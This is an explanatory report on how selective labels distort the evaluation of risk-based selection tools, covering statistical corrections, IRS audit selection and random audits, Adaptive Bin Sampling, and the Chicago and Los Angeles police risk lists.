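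A high hit rate doesn't show how many errors the model missed. Group A's hit rate would be 40% whether all of the 800 unaudited returns were right or all were wrong, so its audits alone are consistent with a base rate anywhere from 8% to 88%. The 20 random audits in group B are more informative about the base rate, but two errors in so small a sample could plausibly come from a base rate anywhere from 1% to 32%.

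### When reweighting works

The standard statistical correction gives more weight to the kinds of cases that inspectors rarely chose. For example, inspectors might audit half of 100 self-employed people at random and find 20 errors, then audit a tenth of 900 employees at random and find three. The raw hit rate is 16%. Counting each audited self-employed person twice and each audited employee ten times gives an estimate of 70 errors among the 1,000 people, or 7%. This estimate is sound because inspectors chose whom to audit purely at random within each category.

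In group A the correction makes matters worse. The records don't show which returns had a tip, so the correction counts each of the 200 audited returns five times. This gives an estimate of 400 wrong returns, when there are only 100.

Recording the tips would not be enough to fix this. Inspectors audited every return with a tip and none without one, so no weighting of the audited returns could make them represent the other 800. Reweighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection, a condition called positivity or overlap. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this condition often fails when experts select the cases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so court records cannot show how they would behave if released. Newer methods still have these requirements. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers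 with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that overlap holds and that the recorded facts account for the selection.

### Comparing inspectors who differ in strictness

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Suppose the court assigns defendants to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a stricter one releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes they know, and use the model to pick the 20 riskiest for detention. They then compare how many of the remaining 70 failed to return with how many of the strict judge's 70 did. Both judges received similar defendants, so fewer failures in the model's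 group would mean that the model improved on the strict judge's choices. The comparison works even if the judges noticed things that nobody recorded.

A tax office learns whether a return contains errors only when an inspector audits it, so the method has to start with the inspector who audits the most. Suppose the office randomly assigns 1,000 returns to each of two inspectors. The first audits 300 and finds errors in 90, and the second audits 100 and finds errors in 45. Researchers use the model to rank the first inspector's 300 audited returns and keep the 100 with the highest scores. If 55 of these contain errors, the model has found ten more incorrect returns than the second inspector did with the same number of audits.

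The first inspector had already narrowed 1,000 returns to 300 before the model chose among them, so the test measures the inspector and the model together. This matters more for audits, where even the busiest inspector opens a minority of returns, than for bail, where the lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. Contraction cannot show whether the model would find errors in the 700 returns the inspector left out, so it does not measure misses.

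Testing a selection model by comparing human decisions requires several decision-makers who differ in strictness and receive similar cases. Tax offices that divide work by region or specialism do not meet this condition. A central tool such as the IRS's Dependent Database leaves few independent human choices to compare. An agency that automates selection may therefore lose the variation in human decisions that it needs to test the automation.

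Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe it as a heuristic and give the same idea a firmer theoretical basis. They treat the random assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, which affects which cases are selected but has no other connection with the outcome. For the two inspectors, their formula divides the difference in errors found by the difference in audits, which gives (90 − 45) / (300 − 100), or 22.5%. This equals the base rate only if the first inspector's additional audits were no more likely to find errors than audits of randomly chosen returns. Inspectors who open the most suspicious returns first would violate that assumption, and Chen and colleagues consider it overly strong. Without it, the audits show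 only that the base rate is between 9% and 79%.

### Assumptions about cases nobody examined

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement among experts instead of disagreement. If experts almost never select a certain kind of case, the researchers assume the experts are right and label those cases as having no problem. A model can then train on these assumed labels together with the observed ones.

They tested this on 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children to the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each child. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days, which the data recorded only if staff had chosen to investigate. One model estimated the chance that staff would investigate each referral. Where this was below 5%, the researchers filled in "no removal" before training a second model to predict removal. The added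 labels made no difference to the second model's overall accuracy, probably because staff dismissed few kinds of referral that consistently. The researchers also made a partly artificial version of the data in which staff were right to dismiss such referrals. A model trained on it without the added labels performed poorly on those referrals. This shows how the method can help when experts are right, but it isn't evidence that they are, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

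This method works poorly for tax audits. Agencies leave most returns unaudited because they lack staff, so the absence of an audit is little evidence that anyone considers a return correct. With a 5% cutoff, the office in the example would label all 980 unaudited returns in group B as correct, including the 98 wrong ones. Consistent decisions can also reflect shared prejudice. Filling in "no misuse" for the students whom DUO's staff habitually passed over would have added the staff's ethnic bias to the training data.

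A more cautious approach is to calculate a range. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) ask analysts to state how much the unselected cases could differ from selected cases with the same recorded facts. In group A, it seems safe to assume that the unaudited returns are no more likely to be wrong than those with tips, which puts the base rate between 8% and 40%. If they are at most half as likely to be wrong, the upper limit falls to 24%. The true figure of 10% lies within both ranges, but the office would need evidence from outside its audit records to justify the second assumption.

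Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third of them and knew only whether those borrowers had defaulted within five months. The researchers built a credit score from the funded loans and measured how well it ranked applicants, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score's accuracy was 0.637 if unfunded applicants were no different from funded ones with the same recorded facts. If unfunded applicants were up to 1.5 times as likely to default, its accuracy could be from 0.575 to 0.705.

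The method can also show how fragile a finding is. Among funded applications, the score's prediction error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes. That gap could disappear across all applications only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A bank can debate whether 1.69 is realistic, which is more useful than a single accuracy figure that leaves the assumption unstated. The ranges would usually be much wider for a tax agency that audits 1% of returns, because it would have outcomes for only those returns, while the bank had outcomes for a third of its cases.

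Facts from outside the selected data can narrow the possibilities further. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) models disease risk using two such constraints. The first fixes the disease's base rate at a known value. The second is an assumption that some characteristics affect who gets tested only through their effect on risk. Height, for example, should not change a woman's chance of a mammogram once the model accounts for her cancer risk.

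The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those tested. The researchers set the base rate for all the women at 2%, which implies a rate of only about 1% among the untested. Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. These women may not be typical of everyone who went untested, but few studies of selective labels can check their predictions on such people. Without the fixed base rate, the model predicted that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical evidence. It had learned this pattern from the tested women, among whom the younger ones were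 at unusually high risk.

An agency that measures its base rate separately, as the Department for Work and Pensions does, could use the first constraint. The constraint would help less if the agency knew only the overall rate. In the two-group example, an office that knew that 200 of the 2,000 returns were wrong could work out that it had missed 118, but not how many of them were in each group. The second constraint is harder to defend in enforcement. Balachandar and colleagues did not apply it to race, deprivation, genetic risk or age, because they had reason to think that these affected testing in other ways. Critics of an agency often dispute that its inspectors respond only to risk.

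### Feeding audit results back into IRS models

Some newer IRS models train on current tax returns instead of past audits, with no labels showing which returns are wrong. One of them estimates the amount on each line of a return from its relationship to other lines, and gives the line a higher risk score the further the reported amount is from the estimate. Training without past audits keeps earlier auditors' habits out of the data, but the model may flag unusual returns that are correct and miss errors that are too common to look unusual.

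In May 2025, TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* urged the IRS to use audit results to monitor and refine its AI case selection models. It also found that the agency lacked an adequate process for showing whether the models performed better than the methods they replaced. The IRS agreed to both of TIGTA's recommendations, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. Both were still listed as open in January 2026.

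Feedback would be most useful for a model that suggests three issues to examine on individual returns already selected by their DIF scores. Examiners can ignore its suggestions or add their own. TIGTA proposed that the IRS stop the model from suggesting issues that consistently lead to no change in tax, and train it to suggest productive issues that examiners had added. The second change would reveal some issues the model missed, but only on audited returns.

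The main risk is that the model's advice shapes the evidence used to judge it. Busy examiners may check little beyond the three suggested issues, and the issues they skip will then appear to have no problems. If the IRS drops an issue after a few unproductive years, it may collect too few results to notice if the problem returns.

A column in Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* objected that past IRS audits are not neutral, citing the higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, and compared TIGTA's proposal with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The objection is strong for models that choose which taxpayers to audit, because they could learn from distorted results, such as EITC audits that taxpayers never answered. It is weaker for the model that suggests issues, since the taxpayer has already been selected using the DIF score.

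Relying on early results creates another selection problem. For 2021 returns, the first audits began in October 2022 and the model last ran in February 2023, so only audits completed within about five months could have provided feedback. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits ending in no change tend to close sooner, so early results would make the model's suggestions look less productive than they were.

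Audit results can support opposite conclusions about a model, depending on the objective. In an IRS pilot, a model for selecting individual tax returns produced more additional tax per hour of work than existing methods, but also more audits that changed nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to use it. The agency tested another model, which selects mid-sized corporations, on past audits and did not run a randomised trial before deploying it. Past audits could show how the model scored returns that earlier methods had chosen, but not what it would find among other returns.

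The IRS has even less evidence about its model for large partnerships. By April 2024 it had picked 82 returns for audit, from partnerships with average assets of more than $10 billion, but TIGTA could not report results because the audits were unfinished. The IRS was also reviewing a sample of partnership returns in which the model had found no risk. Any errors in that sample would be ones the model had missed, which the 82 audits could not reveal because they covered only returns picked for audit.

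## Random audits as a check on risk-based selection

An agency can learn what its selection tool misses only by examining some cases the tool did not pick. In a random audit, officials draw cases by chance, with known probabilities, and examine them regardless of their risk scores.

In the earlier example, an office has 100,000 claims, 5% of them wrong, and staff find 600 errors by checking the 2,000 claims with the highest risk scores. If they also check 500 claims drawn at random from the other 98,000 and find 22 errors, a rate of 4.4%, they can estimate that the tool missed about 4,300 wrong claims. With only 500 checks, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2,700 to 6,500, but before the random checks the office had no evidence about it. Adding the 600 errors from the selected claims gives an estimated base rate of about 4.9%.

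The 500 results also make cleaner training data, because neither an official's suspicion nor an earlier model influenced which claims were checked. But they include only 22 errors, which is very few for a model to learn from. The office also found fewer errors by choosing claims at random. If staff had instead checked the next 500 claims in the ranking, 15% of which were wrong, they would have found 75.

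### The National Research Program

The IRS conducts random audits of individual tax returns under its National Research Program (NRP), and Elzayn and colleagues used these audits to simulate different ways of selecting EITC returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme worked between 2006 and 2014, when it covered about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS sorted returns into classes by income and tax credits claimed, divided each class into smaller groups called strata, and drew returns at random from every stratum. This let it draw heavily from small groups, such as people with very high incomes, and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Examiners checked each return almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only particular issues.

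The IRS uses the results of its random audits to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. It also uses them to estimate improper payments of tax credits and to train the model behind the DIF score. It does not train that model on ordinary audits, so DIF scores avoid the problem of selective labels.

Random audits also find errors that a search for unpaid tax would not target, such as overreported income. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) analysed the audits of people who run their own unincorporated businesses. About 65% had reported too little business income, by an average of roughly $13,500, but 7.5% had reported too much, by an average of about $3,500.

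GAO also lists the approximate size of the sample for each tax year:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS attributed the cut in 2016 to declining resources, and officials told GAO that they expected the sample to stay at 4,000. The sample was larger in 2019 because the IRS ran a trial, drawing 4,000 returns the old way and 4,000 with the help of machine-learning models. It has used only the new method since then.

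Under the new method, the IRS draws 1,500 returns at random from groups that the models define partly by how much an audit might reveal about new kinds of error. Every return has some chance of selection. The IRS chooses the other 2,500 because the models predict a large change in tax, so this part of the sample is closer to ordinary enforcement.

A smaller sample gives less precise estimates, especially for particular groups. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the EITC each year and now includes fewer than 500. In a simple random sample, an estimated error rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points with 2,500 returns and about 3.8 points with 500. Federal guidelines in 2018 called for a margin of 3 points or less on improper payment rates, although later guidelines gave agencies more discretion.

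The IRS is exploring ways to make up for the missing data by adding results from ordinary audits to its estimates. That could bring selective labels back into the one set of figures designed to avoid them, unless its statisticians can fully account for how the IRS chose those audits.

The IRS adopted the new sampling method before evaluating it. According to GAO, the IRS had documented most of the design by August 2025, but its evaluation plan was incomplete and work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

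The estimates also arrive late. The IRS published its figures for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022 and planned to publish the next set in summer 2026. In between, it relies on projections that generally assume people comply at the same rates as before. The IRS projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022 and said the increase from the previous year basically reflected economic growth. If people began to cheat more as audits became rarer, these projections would not show it. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* raises a similar concern.

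Britain's Department for Work and Pensions measures benefit errors much faster. The National Audit Office published the department's 2025-26 estimates in 2026.

### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

Because a stratified sample deliberately includes too many returns from some groups, a plain average of its results is misleading. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each result by the probability of selecting that case:

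$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of returns in the population, *S* is the set of audited returns, *y* is the extra tax an audit finds (the adjustment), and *p* is the probability that a return is selected.

Suppose an office has 1,000 returns. It audits each of the 100 high-risk ones with probability 0.5 and each of the other 900 with probability 0.05. It can expect to audit 50 high-risk returns, with an average adjustment of $2,000, and 45 others, with an average of $200. The plain average of these 95 audits is about $1,147:

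$$\frac{50 \times 2{,}000 + 45 \times 200}{95} \approx 1{,}147$$

The estimator counts each high-risk return twice, because 1/0.5 is 2, and each of the others 20 times, because 1/0.05 is 20:

$$\frac{50 \times 2{,}000 \times 2 + 45 \times 200 \times 20}{1{,}000} = 380$$

The correct average for all 1,000 returns is also $380, so the office can estimate that the returns contain $380,000 in unpaid tax. Its audits found $109,000 of this, which leaves about $271,000 in the returns it did not audit.

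The method works because, averaged over all possible samples, every return counts once. For example, a return with a 5% chance of selection appears in one of every 20 possible samples and counts 20 times when it does. Unlike the office whose inspectors followed tips, this office knows each return's chance of selection because it sets those chances itself, and none is zero.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. If one low-risk return among the 45 had an adjustment of $20,000, it would raise the estimated average by about $400, more than doubling it.

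### Adaptive Bin Sampling

The IRS has traditionally used random audits to measure errors and risk-based audits to collect money. Henderson's team, which included IRS researchers, tested whether one set of audits could do both. They treated audit selection as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options and learns the payoffs of only those it chooses.

Greedy selection always audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustments. For each audit, epsilon-greedy selection picks a return at random with a small probability, ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest predicted adjustment. In both cases, the researchers estimated the population's average adjustment by applying the trained model to all returns, audited or not.

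Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), makes high-risk returns likelier to be audited but leaves every return some chance:

1. A model predicts the adjustment for each return. The agency may audit a few of the highest outright.
2. A formula converts the predictions into scores without changing their order. One setting controls how steeply the scores rise with risk.
3. An algorithm groups returns with similar scores into bins.
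4. For each remaining audit, the agency picks a bin with probability proportional to its average score, and then picks a return from that bin purely at random.
5. After the audits, the agency calculates the Horvitz–Thompson estimate and retrains the model on the new results.

For example, three bins with average scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 would receive about 69%, 23% and 8% of the audits. If the agency did 600 audits and the bins held 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 returns, a return's chance of being audited would be about 42% in the top bin, 4.6% in the middle and 0.8% at the bottom. Larger differences between the scores would bring in more money but make the estimate less stable, because each audited return from the bottom bin would represent more unaudited ones.

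Henderson and colleagues tested these methods on NRP audits for 2006 to 2014, where they knew the result for every return. Each year, a method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data. The table gives results for the best settings. "Bias" is the difference between the average estimate across repetitions and the true average adjustment, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates. Both are percentages of the true average.

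| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ABS, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

ABS found over three times as much unpaid tax as random selection. The second version found 7% less than greedy selection, a difference that could be due to chance.

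The second version of ABS is less accurate than the bias column suggests. Counting both bias and spread, a single estimate was typically off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for epsilon-greedy selection. An agency that needed one figure for one year would have done better with epsilon-greedy selection, despite its bias. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public purposes. The argument for this view is that random errors tend to cancel out when an agency averages several years, whereas a model's bias may persist, and the agency cannot tell how large it is without a random sample.

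The simulation probably overstates how well greedy selection works, because it audited about 6% of the available returns, while the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns for 2014. The researchers warn that greedy selection may not explore enough on its own in a larger population.

### Burden, cost and undetected errors

More than half of the people audited at random owed either nothing more or less than $200 extra, which the researchers counted as no change. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) calls people who undergo these audits "guinea pigs". The service, an independent office within the IRS, points out that they often pay for professional help and spend a lot of time gathering documents, mainly for the benefit of the tax system as a whole.

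Similar complaints ended the NRP's predecessor. After a congressional hearing in 1995, the House Budget Committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the people audited. Congress did not adopt it, and the IRS stopped the audits under pressure. Without them, the IRS could no longer update its selection formulas. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, this probably led to more audits of compliant people and less revenue.

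Compensating taxpayers whose random audits change nothing seems better than abolishing the audits. If 53% of 4,000 audits changed nothing and each of those taxpayers received $3,000, the annual cost would be about $6.4 million. The service also suggests waiving any tax, interest and penalties that these audits produce, except in cases of fraud, because people might then be more open with examiners. Waivers would be harder to defend to taxpayers who paid in full, and the government would lose the revenue.

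Staff time is a larger cost. At about 18 hours each, 4,000 research audits take 72,000 hours, enough for some 48,000 ordinary EITC audits by mail. The IRS has fewer people to do either, since about 3,600 tax examiners left in 2025, according to WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*

Random selection also cannot correct for what examiners overlook. Some examiners find much more unreported income than others on similar returns, so the IRS estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. For 2014 to 2016, this statistical adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so it accounts for nearly half of the published figure.

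GAO found that the IRS had not studied why examiners missed so much. The adjustment for missed errors may be too low if every examiner misses certain errors, or too high if some examiners report errors that do not exist. In one pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues from the NRP's usual examiners. The adjustment method also generally needs each examiner to audit at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, which is harder with a sample of 4,000.

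These gaps affect training data as well as totals. The adjustment raised the estimate for sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion, a larger proportional increase than for individuals overall. A model trained only on the errors examiners detected would tend to underestimate the risk in such returns, even though the IRS had chosen which ones to audit at random.

### Reserving random cases for people to decide

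Random cases can also show whether a tool does better than the staff it replaces. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency that adopts an AI tool has staff handle a random group of cases in the conventional way and compares the results with those of the assisted process. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, investigators would fully investigate some cases without seeing the risk scores. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare the commission's automated flags on investment advisers' disclosures with investigators' own judgement, particularly for disclosures the tool had not flagged.

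Such a group would have given Amsterdam a clear comparison between Smart Check and the city's caseworkers. It would also have kept supplying data as conditions changed, and kept staff in practice at handling cases unaided.

This kind of benchmark compares a tool with people, who may be wrong. A model that matched Amsterdam's caseworkers perfectly would have shared their bias against women and Dutch nationals. For case selection, the agency would also need to investigate a random sample of the cases that both the staff and the tool would have passed over.

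Engstrom and Ho acknowledge other weaknesses. Staff who have grown used to a tool may look only for the problems it usually flags, so their agreement with it would prove little. They recommend using people with long experience from before the tool arrived, but an agency will have fewer of them each year. Staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the reserved cases, while those who favour the tool may put in less effort. Reviewing in teams would make it harder for staff to vary their effort in this way.

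The number of cases an agency should reserve for comparison depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect. If a tool had a hit rate of 30% and unaided staff 20%, about 290 investigated cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 22% and 20%, each group would need about 6,500.

Engstrom and Ho doubt that many agencies would do this voluntarily, because they have more reason to advertise a tool's successes than to look for its failures. They suggest that Congress or the president could require it, or that courts could treat decisions made with an untested tool as arbitrary. The Department for Work and Pensions already makes a related comparison between its Universal Credit advances model and random selection.

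## Police lists of people in Chicago and Los Angeles

In 2013, Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, a selection tool that scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. Its evaluators would have learned the most if high-risk people had been chosen for the list at random, but the department was unwilling to allow that.

In Chicago, a high score could mean that someone was likely to be shot or to shoot someone else. The police could respond by offering help or watching the person more closely, and the score did not indicate which was appropriate. In Los Angeles, Operation LASER ranked people with a points formula and gave patrol officers the names of those at the top. Both programmes had ended by November 2019.

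### How Chicago calculated the scores

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model from 2012 onwards, funded by $3.8 million in federal grants. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two numbers: how many people arrested with them had later died by homicide, and how many homicide victims they were linked to through a shared acquaintance. The model counted only links from the past five years and gave more weight to recent ones, and the estimated risk rose more and more steeply as links accumulated. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

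Someone whose only offence was drug possession could therefore score highly because two friends arrested at the same time were later killed.

By the fifth version, the model used a person's own record instead, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The inputs were age at the latest arrest, incidents as a victim of a shooting or serious assault, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. The sixth version, renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. It sorted people into risk tiers.

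The later versions scored everyone the police had arrested in the preceding four years for any offence, including speeding. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people. Gunshot victims with no arrests could not be scored, because police records gave victims no unique identifying number. The tool was meant to protect people, but 85 of the 405 homicide victims in the year after the pilot began had no criminal record.

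### What officers did in the pilot

In March 2013 police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people. The plan was to list the 20 highest scorers in each of the 22 districts, plus everyone with a score of 500 or more. The threshold therefore varied by district, and the list for a quiet district included people whose scores would not have stood out elsewhere. Headquarters staff also changed the list using their own intelligence information, so the 426 people were not simply the highest scorers.

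Commanders were supposed to choose a suitable intervention for each person, but headquarters gave them almost no guidance. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas. Thirty-three did not mention the list. In most districts, officers just contacted listed people more often, either by visiting them at home or by approaching them when they happened to see them. One district sent letters warning people of their risk and offered help through a non-profit organisation.

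The scores of listed and unlisted people overlapped, so the researchers could do an evaluation without random assignment. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed group in age, sex, race, arrests, earlier police contact and risk score. After weighting, this comparison group was as informative as about 273 people. Some differences in risk score remained, so the researchers also adjusted for those. They could not adjust for whatever headquarters staff knew about people but had not recorded.

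Over the following year, listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have an officer fill out a contact card about them. They were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide. Monthly homicides across the city fell by about four when the list was introduced, but the decline had begun earlier, and the researchers found similar falls when they used any of the previous six months as the start date instead.

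This is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, because so few people on the list were shot. The published estimate and its standard error are consistent with anything from a cut of about 60% in a listed person's odds of being shot to an increase of 75%. The pilot also barely tested prevention, because most districts didn't offer any.

### How a prevention list became a source of suspects

Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 6.7. The estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group. It was also the only significant result among five outcomes, so chance may have played some part.

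More frequent police contact did not explain the difference. The police department said that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this explanation more likely than the possibility that police attention had provoked more shootings. If so, the list may have helped to solve crimes. But people were on it because others around them had died, and the police then used it to decide whom to investigate.

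Using the list this way also makes it look more accurate. From the second version on, the developers could count a prediction as correct if the person was shot or arrested for a shooting. If detectives start with high scorers, they will arrest more of them, and guilty people with low scores are more likely to escape notice. *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (mathbabe blog, 2016) made this objection to the department's habit of citing arrests of listed people as proof that the list worked.

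Chicago police policy later provided for using the scores both to offer help and to select people for prosecution. Under one programme, officers visited high scorers at home to warn them and offer social services. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* reported that 21% of the people officers spoke to had sought help. But anyone visited could face harsher charges if arrested again. Another programme, run with prosecutors, aimed to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders, and commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria for choosing them. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read.

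### The Chicago inspector general's review

The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police department had not updated any scores between August 2016 and January 2019. People kept a high score after years without an arrest, and people arrested for the first time had no score. But Upturn (2017), a non-profit that analysed data the police had released, had publicly reported that the police recalculated scores every day.

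Every officer could see the scores, whether or not their work required it. The sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received scores, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. None of these offices had guidelines for using them. Training materials described the third version and were never updated. The department's data identified 16.3% of the people with scores as gang members, but one commander believed that about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were.

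An arrest counted towards the score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. The inspector general objected that police might in effect punish people for crimes they had not been convicted of. The Dutch tax administration's FSV blacklist had a similar fault, because staff often left a suspicion in place after it proved unfounded.

When the study of the first version came out in August 2016, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. This was a fair point, since the newer model used different inputs, but nobody had evaluated the second to fifth versions, so there was no independent evidence for the version applied to almost 400,000 people. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, having never obtained the model from the institute that built it.

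### What a person in Chicago could find out

DNAinfo (2017) reported that the police published 398,684 scores in 2017, with the names removed, after a legal battle with the Chicago Sun-Times. Outsiders could then study the list, but people could not learn their own scores from it. Some learned theirs when officers came to their door.

Upturn counted 127,513 people whose records in the data showed no arrest or shooting. About 90,000 of them had scores that the police considered high risk. Since only people with an arrest received a score, they had probably been arrested for offences that the published data left out. They would still have struggled to see why the police thought they were likely to be involved in a shooting.

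South Side Weekly described a teenager with four drug arrests, none for violence or guns, who had the maximum score of 500, while other people with similar records scored lower. According to a summary in View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, the newspaper traced the difference to an undisclosed second step, which adjusted each person's score using the records of people arrested with them. This conflicts with the inspector general's account, in which the fifth version no longer used shared arrests. Either way, the teenager could not have worked out the score from the published criteria, and so had little basis for disputing it. The inspector general's review mentions no procedure for appealing.

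### Los Angeles's points formula

Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began in one police area in 2011 and had reached 16 of the city's 21 areas by 2018. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumours. One part of the programme sent patrols to places with a lot of gun crime, and the other, the Chronic Offender Program, selected individuals for police attention.

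Analysts in each area read arrest reports, crime reports and the cards that officers fill out after questioning someone in the street. When they found someone who seemed to be involved in violence or gun crime, they added up points. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives both versions of the formula:

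| Criterion | Points from 2011 | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contact" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The 12 people with the most points went on the area's list, even if the area had little violence. From 2017, analysts also named five to ten substitutes.

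The last criterion allowed a police stop to raise a person's rank. Suppose two men are tied at 20 points for the twelfth and final place on the list. An officer stops one of them, lets him go and fills out a card. He now has 21 points and goes on the list, which gives other officers a reason to look for him. If they stop him and fill out another card, he has 22. Five cards were worth as much as an arrest for a violent crime, even if the stops uncovered no offence.

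Staff told the auditors that a card counted only if it came from an incident involving a gun. That would have limited this effect, but no written rule defined a "quality" contact. Most people in the programme's database had fewer than five such contacts, though a few had between 20 and 45.

For each person on the list, analysts were supposed to produce a Chronic Offender Bulletin with a photograph, address, vehicles, arrest history and recent police contacts. Officers saw the bulletins at the start of a shift and could open them in their cars. The approved template stated that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. The programme's instructions were looser, telling officers that they "may stop" listed people and that "in many situations" stops should be constitutional and legal. One area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person or,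 in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

### What the 2019 audit found

The programme's database listed 637 people when the police suspended it in August 2018. Analysts had recorded separate points for each criterion for only 255 of them. Of those, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. Some may have had older violent records, since the 2017 formula covered only the last two years. But the programme was meant to find the people most active in violence, and it used recent arrests to measure that activity.

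Another 112 people in the database had no points. The auditors visited eight areas and found that two never used the formula, five accepted informal suggestions from officers, and three included people arrested only for property crimes. The formula was easy to understand, like DUO's checklist for student grants, but staff could ignore it.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General also found evidence that the programme affected people less than its critics feared. Nearly a third of those in the database had no recorded follow-up. When officers tried to locate people or check on their parole or probation, they failed to find them about 70% of the time. The ethnic make-up of the active list was close to that of people arrested for serious violent crimes. Black people made up 31% of those listed and 34% of those arrested. This comparison cannot show whether the arrests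 were even-handed. For about half of the recorded events, including most arrests and stops, the auditors could not tell whether the programme was the cause.

Four of the eight areas sent listed people a letter saying that the police had noticed their repeated arrests and suggesting organisations that could help. The other four did not notify the people they listed. Nobody on the lists had a right to see the reasons or to appeal, and the auditors recommended introducing both rights.

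They also pointed out that the police had never settled the programme's objective. It began as a way to arrest people and remove them from a neighbourhood, but later documents emphasised deterring them. An arrest counts as a success under the first aim and a failure under the second, so the same record could support opposite conclusions about whether the programme worked.

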